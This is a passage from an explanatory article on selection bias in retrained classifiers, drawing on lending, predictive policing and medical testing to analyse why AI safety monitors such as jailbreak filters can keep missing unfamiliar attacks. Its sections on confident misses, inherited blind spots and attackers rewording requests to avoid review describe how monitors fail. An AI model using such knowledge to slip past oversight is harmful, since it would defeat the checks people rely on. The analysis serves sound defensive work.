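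The proof uses a small example. Every case is positive, but 10% have the feature *x* = 1 and 90% have *x* = −1. The model has one adjustable number, *θ*, which can range from 0 to some maximum, say 5. It converts the score *θx* into a probability that the case is positive, so a higher *θ* raises the estimate for the first group and lowers it for the second. When the model is trained on all the labels, the best choice is *θ* = 0, which gives both groups a probability of 50%.

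Suppose a model with *θ* slightly above 0 is in use and the threshold is a score of 0. Only cases with *x* = 1 reach the threshold, and they are all positive, so retraining pushes *θ* to its maximum of 5. The new model gives these cases a 99.3% chance of being positive and the other 90% of the population a 0.7% chance, although they are all positive too.

The model in this example is deliberately too rigid to give both groups a high score. A more flexible model could, but nothing in the labelled cases would train it to.

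Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against a cautious estimate of the error on unlabelled cases. They assume a limit on how fast the chance of a positive outcome can change between similar cases. If it can change by at most 0.15 per unit of distance, and a labelled case one unit away has a chance of 0.30, the unlabelled case has a chance between 0.15 and 0.45. They train against the worst value in that range. They prove that if retraining with full labels would have led to a stable model, retraining with their method stays within a fixed distance of that model. The distance shrinks as the ranges narrow.

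In a simulation of lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method came closer than any other to the model that had all the labels. Another method, which reused data from earlier rounds, gave almost the same results as training on the latest accepted applicants alone.

The weak point is the limit on how fast the chance can change, which cannot be learned from accepted cases alone when the threshold is fixed. The main experiments therefore assumed that the lender knew the limit, and setting it 50% too high or too low made no visible difference to the average loss. In another experiment, the researchers estimated the limit from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method benefits from a few labels for cases that the threshold did not select.

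Sometimes a decision-maker can even have good reason to stop learning. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* analyses a decision-maker, such as a lender, whose applicants all have the same unknown chance of repaying. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, the best policy is to stop lending once the results look poor enough. The lender's estimate of that chance then never changes, even if the first borrowers were just unlucky. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always leaves some chance of making another loan. A monitoring team that judges its filter by this month's results has a similar reason to stop checking traffic that has rarely turned out harmful.

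### Patrols that confirm their own predictions

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. But officers record crime where they patrol, so the records partly reflect where the software has already sent them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Each day a ball is drawn and put back, and an officer goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

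If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each gets settles at a value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on early luck. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area eventually gets almost all the patrols, whereas dividing them in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, using police records and estimates of drug use. The area with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with 100%.

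Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where officers patrol. They weaken it more when they carry more weight in the data. The researchers' formula gives the first of the two Oakland areas about 60% of patrols if residents' reports carry half the weight, 78% if they carry a tenth and 97% if they carry a hundredth. Reports of missed attacks have the same effect in monitoring. If few come in and engineers treat each one as a single extra training example, the reports will hardly change the outcome.

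Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the incidents that patrols record. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to the other, the system discards 90% of the incidents found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. If crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The urn converges to the true proportions. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial system, its patrol shares were very noisy but stayed around the right values.

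This correction is related to reweighting and has the same limit, since it needs at least a few patrols in every area. Exchanges below a fixed threshold are like an area that officers never visit, so there are no records to keep or discard. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that it may not work otherwise.

### Confident misses in GuardChain

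Research on AI monitors has tested the second step of the loop, in which the filter decides what to escalate. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardChain, a pipeline that detects jailbreaks. A list of text patterns catches obvious attacks. LightGBM, a classifier that needs little computing power, then scores the remaining prompts from 0 to 1 using the frequency of words and short strings of characters. It allows prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and escalates those in between to Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics processor.

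The researchers combined nine public collections into 43,523 prompts, of which 55% were attacks. When they mixed all nine and split them at random into training and test data, LightGBM on its own caught 95.9% of the attacks. When they trained it on four collections and tested it on the other five, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, it caught 26.0% of the attacks. This gap is similar to the one between kinds A and B, and a team that tested only on familiar collections would not have noticed it.

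In the pipeline, the text patterns and LightGBM together missed 2,307 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks, or 72.2%. Mamba caught 397 of these, leaving 1,910 missed. Mamba caught 97.5% of the unfamiliar attacks when it checked every prompt, but the pipeline caught 40% because most of the attacks it missed never reached Mamba.

At most 1,910 of the 2,307 misses, or 60% of all attacks, were confident enough to avoid escalation. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 that way, but Mamba recovered 397 of them, which it could not have done without receiving them. The confident misses occurred because LightGBM gives almost no weight to words absent from its training data, so it scores an attack in new vocabulary as harmless rather than uncertain.

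Mamba's result probably looks better than it would on truly new attacks. The researchers used a single trained version of Mamba for all their jailbreak tests, and its training data may well have included examples from all nine collections. Two other language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeBERTa-v3, had F1 scores of 79.5 and 64.5 on the other five collections when trained on the four, and 99.7 and 96.9 when trained on the mixture of all nine. A model that flagged every prompt would score 98.5, because nearly everything in this test set is an attack. Even so, the gains show how much a few familiar examples can help, and the retraining loop may fail to supply those examples.

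GuardChain's lightweight classifier is also cruder than Anthropic's activation probe. The researchers tested only a single pass through the filter and did not retrain the classifier on what it escalated.

### Labels from an older monitor

A blind spot can also pass from one monitor to the next through the labels. Engineers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, using "soft" labels, such as a 70% chance of harm, which carry more information than "hard" labels of harmful or harmless. But if the larger model gives kind B a 2% chance of harm, the small one will learn to treat kind B as harmless. Unlike missing labels, these wrong labels can affect exchanges from any source, even a random sample.

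Anthropic's probe is a partial test of whether a monitor inherits the misses of the classifier that labels its training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on soft labels from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. They report similar performance with hard labels from their synthetic data pipeline, so the probe did not depend on another classifier's judgements. They measured performance on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used in classifier training, which makes this a better test than a random split. However, both versions of the probe could miss a kind of attack that no red-teamer tried, and the results would not show it.

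Labels from a larger monitor can also help. If the larger monitor could recognise 30 of the 40 daily exchanges of kind B, running it on all traffic for one day would give the next filter 30 examples to train on instead of 4. The new filter would inherit the larger monitor's mistakes rather than the old filter's, which is an improvement if the larger monitor makes fewer.

### What breaks the loop

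No published study has shown a deployed AI safety pipeline losing the ability to catch a kind of attack in this way over successive rounds of retraining. The policing and lending loops were simulated, and GuardChain was never retrained. OpenAI's moderation classifier was trained partly on text that its earlier versions had selected, but its training data also included random samples, and it improved. The lack of a documented case is only weakly reassuring, because a team whose filter kept missing a kind of attack could still see excellent test scores and find nothing to report.

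The most natural way for a filter to avoid this problem is to generalise. A filter that has learned what makes kind A harmful may recognise the same purpose in kind B, so that *R* is well above 1 from the start. The two commercial filters in the web security study may have done this. Generalisation is more likely when a known request is disguised in a new way than when the topic itself is new.

Escalating more traffic also helps. If kind B scores like ordinary harmless traffic, a filter that escalates 5% of that traffic catches about two of the 40 exchanges a day by accident, and one that escalates 10% catches about four. In GuardChain, widening the band of doubtful scores from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised the pipeline's F1 score on unfamiliar attacks from 47.8 to 57.3. But a wider band only reaches attacks that score near the threshold, while random escalation can reach any attack. Random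 checks find few attacks when the kind is rare. At the invented service, checking 1,000 random unescalated exchanges a day would find one of kind B only about every 26 days.

Outside reports don't depend on the filter's score, and a single report can lead engineers to many training examples. The bank that complained about gambling requests told Ming and colleagues what kind of request to look for. At the invented service, engineers with a similar tip could search the past month's stored traffic for similar exchanges. If they found half of the 1,080 exchanges of kind B that the filter had missed, they would gain 540 examples, more than four times as many as a month of ordinary review had supplied.

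## Reject inference: how lenders estimate the applicants they refused

Lenders also train each new credit model on loans that an earlier model approved. They usually try to correct the resulting bias with reject inference, a group of methods for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders have occasionally accepted people they would normally refuse, which let researchers compare the estimates with actual repayment. Most methods did little better than ignoring the refused applicants, and some did worse.

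### The missing outcomes

A credit model estimates an applicant's chance of default from recorded facts such as age, housing and past debts. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is too high and learns the outcome only for the others. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, they contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome and 337,277 refused applications. Of the loans, 8,644 (16%) ended in default. The default rate for all applicants could have been anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant had repaid, to 89%, if none had.

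The records of the two groups also differ. LendingClub recorded the amount that a refused applicant requested, but for an issued loan it might record a smaller amount set by its credit department. A model could therefore treat a difference in bookkeeping as a sign of risk.

As in monitoring, a model can also make mistakes when selection depended on something unrecorded. If a bank lent to people without a steady job only when they had wealthy relatives, but didn't record the relatives, a model trained on those loans might rate anyone without a steady job as safe.

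### Guessing the missing labels

The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a default. This assumes the old model never refused anyone who would have repaid, and trains the new model to repeat the old refusals.

In extrapolation, the lender trains a model on accepted applicants and uses it to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default. The lender then labels refused applicants above a cutoff as defaults and the others as repaid, and trains a new model on everyone. This assumes that the pattern among accepted applicants continues among refused ones. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) also criticizes the method for pushing the new model's estimates too close to 0% and 100%. With a 50% cutoff, for example, an applicant with a 30% chance of default enters the training data as certain to repay.

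Fuzzy augmentation avoids this by entering the same applicant twice, as a default with a weight of 0.3 and as a repaid loan with a weight of 0.7. But Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that with logistic regression, a standard model in credit scoring, the result is identical to ignoring refused applicants. The two entries add

0.3 × ln *p* + 0.7 × ln(1 − *p*)

to the quantity that training maximises, where *p* is the new model's estimate of the applicant's risk. This expression is largest at *p* = 0.3, which is the old model's estimate. The old model also fits the accepted applicants as well as possible, so training leaves it unchanged.

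Parcelling allows for refused applicants being riskier than accepted ones with the same score, perhaps because a loan officer noticed a problem that is missing from the records. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants, scores everyone and divides the scores into bands. In each band it multiplies the accepted applicants' default rate by a "prudence factor", usually above 1, and randomly labels that share of the refused applicants as defaults. It then trains a new model on everyone. In this invented example the factor is 1.5:

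| Risk band | Accepted | Defaults | Default rate | Refused | Assumed default rate | Refused labelled as defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 16 | 2% | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 10% | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| High | 50 | 10 | 20% | 700 | 30% | 210 |
| All | 1,150 | 56 | 4.9% | 1,000 | 24.3% | 243 |

The refused applicants' estimated default rate is 24.3%. It would be 16.2% with a factor of 1 and 32.4% with a factor of 2. The lender's data gives no reason to prefer any of these figures. Ehrhardt and colleagues used 1.15 in their tests, a common choice at their bank, but they describe the factor as expert judgement that nobody can verify. The estimate also depends heavily on just 50 accepted applicants in the high-risk band, because their default rate is the basis for 210 of the 243 assumed defaults.

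Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that self-training repeats extrapolation in small steps. A model trained on accepted applicants scores the refused ones and labels only those it classifies most confidently. These join the training data, and a new model scores the rest, until no confident cases remain. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. Refused applicants come from a different population than accepted ones, so the first model may assign wrong labels with high confidence, and later models then train on those labels.

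Agreement with a lender's past refusals doesn't show that such guesses are right. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian businesses, applied a model trained on approved applicants to 264 refused ones. The model rated 256 as high risk and none as low risk, which the researchers took as a sign that the refusals reflected genuine risk. But nobody knows how many of the 264 would have defaulted, and a model that extrapolated badly to these businesses could have given the same result.

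### Reweighting and Heckman's correction

Lenders also use the reweighting described earlier, which they call augmentation, with weights based on each applicant's estimated chance of acceptance. This method requires no invented labels, but it still needs overlap and labels that are missing at random. Ehrhardt's bank, for example, never lent to jobless people, so there was no overlap for them.

The economist James Heckman's correction, published in 1979, is for cases where acceptance depended on something missing from the records. Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, sets it out for lending. With the outcome written as default, the two equations are

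acceptance: *a* = *wγ* + *u*

default: *d* = *xβ* + *e*

The lender accepts an applicant if *a* is at least 0, and an accepted applicant defaults if *d* is at least 0. The method estimates *γ* and *β*, the weights on the recorded facts *w* and *x*. The errors *u* and *e* represent everything missing from the records. The method assumes that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*.

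If loan officers notice real signs of trustworthiness, *ρ* is negative. Applicants with weak records get loans only if *u* is high, and a high *u* tends to go with a low *e*, so those who get loans default less often than their records suggest. If *ρ* is zero, the unrecorded reasons for acceptance are unrelated to default, and the method has nothing to correct.

Among accepted applicants, the average of *d* is

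*xβ* + *ρH*, where *H* = φ(*wγ*) ÷ Φ(*wγ*).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. *H* is largest for applicants who were unlikely to get a loan. It is 0.80 for an applicant whose records gave a 50% chance of acceptance and 0.05 for one with a 98% chance. If *ρ* is −0.5, accepted applicants who had a 50% chance have an average *d* 0.40 lower than all applicants with the same records. For those who had a 98% chance, the difference is 0.02.

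To apply the correction, the lender fits the acceptance equation to all applicants and calculates *H* for each accepted one. It then fits the default equation to the accepted applicants with *H* as an extra feature, and the coefficient on *H* estimates *ρ*. Because default is a yes-or-no outcome, researchers often use a related model, the bivariate probit, which fits both equations together.

The acceptance equation should include some facts that the default equation lacks. Banasik and Crook (2007) call this vital to the method in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*. They also point out that the correction does nothing if the lender followed an automatic rule exactly and recorded all its inputs, because *u* is then zero for everyone and cannot be correlated with *e*. Paradoxically, this is true even if the new model's estimates are biased because it lacks one of the old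 rule's inputs.

### Tests against known outcomes

The most informative early tests used data from a lender in Britain that occasionally accepted almost everyone, at its own expense, so that it could build models without reject inference. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, studied 12,208 people who had applied in 1997. They counted an account as bad if it went to debt recovery within 12 months. They built a mock acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and applied it to the 9,668 in England and Wales. 89% of accounts were good in the fifth that the rule rated best, compared with 45% in the fifth it rated worst.

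The researchers then pretended that the lender had accepted only the best fifth. They trained models on two-thirds of that group and tested them on 3,222 applicants of all kinds:

| Training data | Applicants classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Best fifth only | 70.2% |
| Best fifth, with reweighting | 69.8% |
| Best fifth, with extrapolation | 69.8% |
| All applicants, with true outcomes | 73.7% |

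Even knowing the true outcomes of the refused applicants would have added only about 3.5 percentage points, and neither method achieved any of that gain. Under more lenient mock rules, the effect of reweighting ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.4.

Only 11% of accounts in the best fifth were bad, compared with 33% among all applicants, so the model's cutoff was far too lenient. Crook and Banasik adjusted the cutoff to match the true share of bad accounts, without changing how the model ranked people. This raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.6%, a larger gain than either method produced.

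The 2007 paper explains why reweighting failed. The best fifth's training data contained 167 people whom a model of the acceptance rule predicted it would refuse. Reweighting made these 167 represent more than 5,000 refused applicants. But 90% of the 167 had good accounts, compared with 61% of the applicants the mock rule refused.

Banasik and Crook also tried the bivariate probit. The estimated correlations between the errors were between −0.01 and −0.10, none was statistically significant, and accuracy hardly changed. Combining the probit with reweighting reduced accuracy for the best fifth to 56.8%, below the 67% the lender would have got by calling every account good. In *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, another paper on the same data, they found that reweighting made little difference to models with fewer variables, apart from a hint of benefit for very small models when the lender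 had refused most applicants.

These results come from one unusual lender. Under its normal rule, it accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those accounts turned out bad. Data from these accounts therefore already included many bad borrowers, which probably explains why adding the remaining applicants to the training data improved accuracy so little.

A lender can use proxy outcomes for the applicants it refused, such as how they repaid other lenders. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, tested this practice on a nationally representative sample of credit-bureau records. Ignoring refused applicants made forecasts of default significantly less accurate but hardly affected how well models ranked people by risk. This fits the British result, where correcting the cutoff helped more than changing the ranking. However,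 people whom every lender refused have no repayment record to use as a proxy.

Ehrhardt and colleagues tested several reject inference methods on three portfolios from the French lender Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, one with about 200,000 loans and two with about 30,000 each. They hid the outcomes of the riskiest loans, raising the cutoff until about half the loans remained. No method was significantly and consistently better than logistic regression on the remaining loans. The "refused" borrowers had all received loans, so the test did not include people the lender had turned away.

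The same researchers also ran simulations in which they knew every outcome. When logistic regression suited the data, ignoring refused applicants worked well, and reweighting and parcelling performed worse as the cutoff rose. A Gaussian mixture did better than all of them at high cutoffs. It models how the features of good and bad applicants are distributed, so it can learn from applicants without labels. On the real portfolios, a similar model was slightly worse than logistic regression at low cutoffs and promising at high ones.

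Nguyen reached a more favourable conclusion about reject inference, using 198,587 applications to a large French bank. Reweighting and parcelling gave better results than fuzzy augmentation and Heckman's correction. However, the bank had refused 142,571 of the applications and did not know how those applicants would have repaid, so Nguyen could not check the estimates for them, which mattered most.

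### Gains from a more cautious method

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest improvement in these tests. It used data on 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications to Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers missed at least three months of payments on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the ordinary accepted ones.

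The researchers propose bias-aware self-learning, a more cautious form of self-training. It drops the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because their labels would be unreliable, and those most similar to accepted ones, because their labels would add little. A simple model then scores a random selection of the rest and labels only the clearest cases, marking more as defaults than as repaid loans. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process stops when this second model's estimated performance no longer improves.

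The table gives results on the 1,967 random loans. AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. The last column is the share of accepted loans that would be bad if a lender accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

| Method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Count all refusals as defaults | 0.668 | 31.4% |
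| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Extrapolation with a fixed cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's correction in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The new method would prevent about 18 bad loans per 1,000, which is useful to a lender. In simulations, where the researchers could calculate the loss caused by selection bias, it recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

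Counting all refusals as defaults did worst, probably because it mislabelled many applicants who would have repaid. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, about 78% of the refused applicants would have had to default to give an overall default rate of 66%, so more than a fifth of the refused applicants would have been labelled wrongly.

Kozodoi and colleagues gained more by improving how they tested models. Their Bayesian evaluation uses an older score to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, then randomly labels each one as defaulting or repaying according to that chance. It calculates the new model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats the process many times and averages the results. The typical error in a model's estimated AUC was 0.123 when they tested it on accepted applicants alone, and Bayesian evaluation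 reduced this to 0.011.

The paper estimates that a lender using this evaluation to choose its acceptance rate could earn up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.07 cents more from bias-aware self-learning. It also puts the evaluation's benefit at $29.27 on an average loan of $375, or 7.8 cents per dollar, which is inconsistent with the 5.67-cent maximum.

In their earlier paper, Kozodoi and colleagues trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants, as is usual, and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the model that did best on accepted applicants was little better than choosing one at random.

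*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference can raise accuracy over repeated retraining while recall collapses. A team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that its model was improving.

### Can lenders infer refused cases at all?

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), David Hand and William Henley raised a more basic objection, which Banasik and Crook summarise as a dilemma. If a single model describes accepted and refused applicants equally well, reject inference is unnecessary, because the lender can learn that model from the accepted applicants without bias, though with some loss of precision from having less data. If no single model describes both groups, the lender cannot learn from the accepted applicants how the refused ones differ, so reject inference needs further assumptions or data.

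Banasik and Crook reply that a lender cannot tell which situation it is in, so it can use reject inference as a safeguard that may reduce the bias and at worst does nothing. But in their own experiments, reweighting sometimes made the model clearly worse.

Chen and Åstebro state the extra assumption openly. Their method, described in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference* (2003), calculates the lowest and highest possible default rate in each score band, then uses outside information to choose a figure in between. Suppose a band contains 40 accepted applicants, of whom 4 defaulted, and 60 refused ones. The default rate for all 100 must lie between 4% and 64%. If the lender believes that refused applicants would default twice as often as accepted ones, it assumes that 12 of the 60 would default, which gives an overall rate of 16%.

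A later version of the paper, *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2012), reports better classification than traditional methods on real data when labels are not missing at random. But if a lender refuses everyone below a fixed score, the bands below it contain no accepted applicants. Chen and Åstebro acknowledge that the estimates for those bands then come entirely from prior beliefs and the assumed reason for the missing labels. On balance, this supports Hand and Henley's argument.

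*The price of a weak shadow variable*, a recent reanalysis of German data, reaches a similar conclusion. A bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. An earlier study, which the paper's author had worked on, used a statistical method to correct for the refused applicants' missing outcomes. The paper reproduces that study's result but concludes that the data cannot identify what the method is supposed to correct.

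The gains at Monedo are also consistent with Hand and Henley. Bias-aware self-learning adds assumptions about which refused applicants a model can label reliably and how many would default. Those assumptions seem to have suited Monedo's applicants, but only the loans granted at random could confirm that.

### The cost of finding out

A lender that accepts some applicants it would normally refuse learns whether they repay, but it also takes on more bad debt. The British lender's normal rule would have refused about 4,100 of the 12,208 applicants. Based on the reported rates, roughly 1,800 of those accounts went bad and more than half were good.

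Monedo's random sample allows a rough estimate of what such data costs. If the 1,967 loans had gone bad at the ordinary rate of 39%, there would have been about 530 fewer bad loans. Kozodoi and colleagues use averages from the American market, a $375 loan with 17.33% interest. In one calculation, they assume that a lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. On those figures, each additional bad loan costs about $220, and the whole sample about $117,000. If the sample improved lending decisions by 5.67 cents per dollar, it would pay for itself after about 5,500 loans. A lender with larger loans would need a much bigger budget for the same number of outcomes.

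A lender can reduce the cost by choosing which refused applicants to accept. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) proposes lending to the applicants whose outcomes should improve the model most. In preliminary results, the best of three selection rules chose applicants on whom several models disagreed. This rule can miss a group that all the models confidently misjudge, while selecting applicants at random would eventually include people from that group.

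### From refused loans to unescalated traffic

A monitoring team can borrow these methods by treating reviewed exchanges as accepted loans and unescalated exchanges as refused applications. The equivalent of counting every refusal as a default is counting every unescalated exchange as harmless. At the invented service, this would be correct for 949,956 of 950,000 exchanges, or 99.995%. But the other 44 are the missed attacks the team wants to find, so a method that did badly in lending could be almost perfectly accurate in monitoring without finding any of them.

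Parcelling is harder to justify for safety monitors. Lenders usually set the prudence factor above 1 because they expect refused applicants to be riskier than accepted ones with the same score. Unescalated exchanges should normally be less harmful than escalated ones, which suggests a factor below 1, but it might need to be above 1 if attackers know how to avoid the filter. If the filter uses a fixed threshold, the score bands below it contain no reviewed exchanges, so there is no observed harm rate to multiply by the factor.

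Heckman's correction suits an automatic filter even less. The filter follows its rule exactly, so if a company records all the inputs, no part of the decision is left unexplained for the correction to use. This is the paradoxical situation that Banasik and Crook describe. The correction might be more useful at a later stage, where analysts choose which flagged accounts to investigate and may rely on impressions they do not write down.

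The more successful methods also help less when the outcome is rare. In simulations, bias-aware self-learning helped most when 2% to 5% of accepted applicants defaulted, and its advantage shrank when defaults were rarer. In the invented service's reviewed sample, only 0.3% of exchanges are harmful. The method also discards the unlabelled cases least like the labelled ones, and these may include some unfamiliar attacks.

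Bayesian evaluation needs a realistic probability of harm for every unescalated exchange. The filter's raw scores cannot be used as these probabilities, because a score of 0.1 cannot mean a 10% chance of harm when nearly all the traffic is harmless. The team would have to convert the scores into probabilities using labels from unescalated traffic. If it used labels from reviewed exchanges instead, it would be extrapolating below the threshold, and an attack that the filter wrongly gave a very low score would still count as almost certainly harmless.

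Knowing the overall rate of harm would also help the service less than it helped the British lender. A lender can use that rate to move its cutoff because its model still ranks applicants fairly well. If the service learned that it received 200 attacks a day, it would know that it was missing 44, but lowering its filter's threshold slightly would not catch attacks that score close to zero.

Attackers can also react faster than borrowers, because they can reword a request within minutes. Some loan applicants may lie about their circumstances, but they cannot quickly change a record of past debts. Attackers' speed makes it riskier to extrapolate from the attacks in the reviewed sample to those that got through.

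Monitoring has a large advantage over lending because a missed exchange can still be labelled later. A refused loan never has an outcome, since the applicant never received the money. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) draws this distinction for an automated system that trades crypto tokens. When the system decides against buying a token, the token's price continues to move, so researchers can record what happened instead of estimating it from the tokens the system bought. Likewise, reviewers can read an unescalated exchange for as long as the company keeps the text. The label is a reviewer's judgement rather than an observed outcome, and it comes too late to stop the reply, but obtaining it requires nothing comparable to making a bad loan.

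Keeping the text raises privacy concerns, as keeping records of refused applicants does for lenders. Bias-aware self-learning and Bayesian evaluation both need those records, and Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that storing them poses difficult questions of privacy and consumer protection.

Reviewing old exchanges also costs much less than making bad loans. If each took two minutes, a person could read 1,967 unescalated exchanges in about 66 hours. But about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans were bad, whereas a random sample of 1,967 unescalated exchanges at the invented service would have only a 9% chance of including even one attack.

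## How filtered test data distorts measured recall

In the tests on Monedo's loans, better evaluation helped more than better training. Medical researchers have long studied the evaluation problem by itself. A heart scan is easier on the patient than the invasive examination that shows for certain whether an artery is blocked, so doctors mostly order the invasive examination after a positive scan. If a hospital calculates the scan's accuracy only from patients who had the invasive examination, the result is distorted by the verification bias mentioned in the first section.

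Medical papers call recall "sensitivity". They pair it with specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.

### The correction for unchecked negatives

Suppose 10,000 people take a test. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive, but only a random tenth of those who test negative.

| Test result | Examined and ill | Examined and healthy | Not examined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
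| Positive | 300 | 700 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Negative | 9 | 891 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

Among the people whom doctors examined, 309 were ill and the test caught 300 of them, a sensitivity of 97.1%. It cleared 891 of the 1,591 healthy people, a specificity of 56.0%. But each examined person with a negative result represents ten people who tested negative, so about 90 of the 9,000 people with negative results are ill and 8,910 are healthy. The corrected sensitivity is 300 out of 390, or 76.9%, and the corrected specificity is 8,910 out of 9,610, or 92.7%. Counting only the examined people leaves out about a fifth of those who are ill and greatly overstates the false alarm rate.

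This correction is known as the Begg and Greenes method, which Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive from Bayes' rule. If *T* is 1 for a positive test and *D* is 1 for a person who is ill, then

sensitivity = P(*T* = 1) × P(*D* = 1 | *T* = 1) ÷ [P(*T* = 1) × P(*D* = 1 | *T* = 1) + P(*T* = 0) × P(*D* = 1 | *T* = 0)].

The hospital knows how many people tested positive and negative. It does not know the rate of illness in each group, so it uses the rate among those whom doctors examined. This is valid if labels are missing at random among people with the same test result. In the example, the formula gives

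(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.030 ÷ 0.039 = 76.9%.

Precision needs no correction here. It is 30% either way, because doctors examined every positive.

The naive sensitivity also rises when doctors examine fewer negatives. It would be about 99.7% if they examined 90 instead of 900, and 100% if they examined none.

Arifin and Yusof apply the method to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 had the invasive examination, 30% of those with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. The correction lowers sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. However, the corrected sensitivity depends on just five ill patients among the 44 examined after a negative scan, and its 95% interval is 68% to 93%.

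Doctors may also have chosen patients partly by signs of illness that were not recorded in the data. A method that allows for this estimates sensitivity at 71.2% and specificity at 64.4%, but it relies on a statistical model of how illness affected the doctors' choices. It also raises the estimate of precision from 45.7% to 65.5%. Measured precision is therefore reliable only when reviewers check all the positives or a representative sample of them.

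Another approach, which Arifin and Yusof attribute to Zhou, is to calculate a range for sensitivity. In the invented example, if ill people with negative results were twice as likely to be examined as healthy people with negative results, the 9 confirmed cases would represent about 45 ill people instead of 90, and sensitivity would be 87%. If the ill people were half as likely to be examined, the 9 cases would represent about 178, and sensitivity would be 63%. The second case resembles the situation of a monitoring team whose attackers know how to stay out of the reviewed sample.

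### The size of the error

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to monitoring. Hospitals use algorithms to search electronic health records for patients with a condition, and clinicians check the results by reading patients' charts. They can read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags, but there are too many unflagged patients to do the same for them.

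The simulation used groups of 3,000 patients, of whom 5% to 20% had the condition. Reviewers read the charts of all the patients flagged as positive and a random 150 to 400 of the rest. Across 162 scenarios, unweighted estimates from the reviewed charts overstated sensitivity (recall) by 12.9 percentage points on average and understated specificity by 38.1 points, but precision was exact. Weighting the unflagged patients to account for their chance of selection reduced the error in sensitivity to about half a point.

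They also tested the method on records of breast cancer patients, where the true answer was known because clinicians had read every chart. In one group of 2,503 patients, the algorithm had found 63.0% of the cases in which the cancer returned within three years. The researchers drew 500 samples of 125 negatives each, and the weighted estimates averaged 65.5%. Based on the published counts, the naive estimate would have averaged about 97%, so the correction removed most of the bias. Because the samples were small, individual estimates still varied widely, and 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%.

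Random selection matters too. In a further simulation, the odds that reviewers would pick a negative who was ill were 20% higher than for a healthy patient of similar predicted risk. This made the weighted estimates of sensitivity too low.

The invented service with a million exchanges a day reviews no unescalated traffic, so it cannot use the Begg and Greenes formula. The formula needs the rate of harm among reviewed negatives, which here would be zero divided by zero. Its naive recall is 156 out of 156, or 100%, and any other filter would also get 100% on its own escalated traffic, however many attacks it missed.

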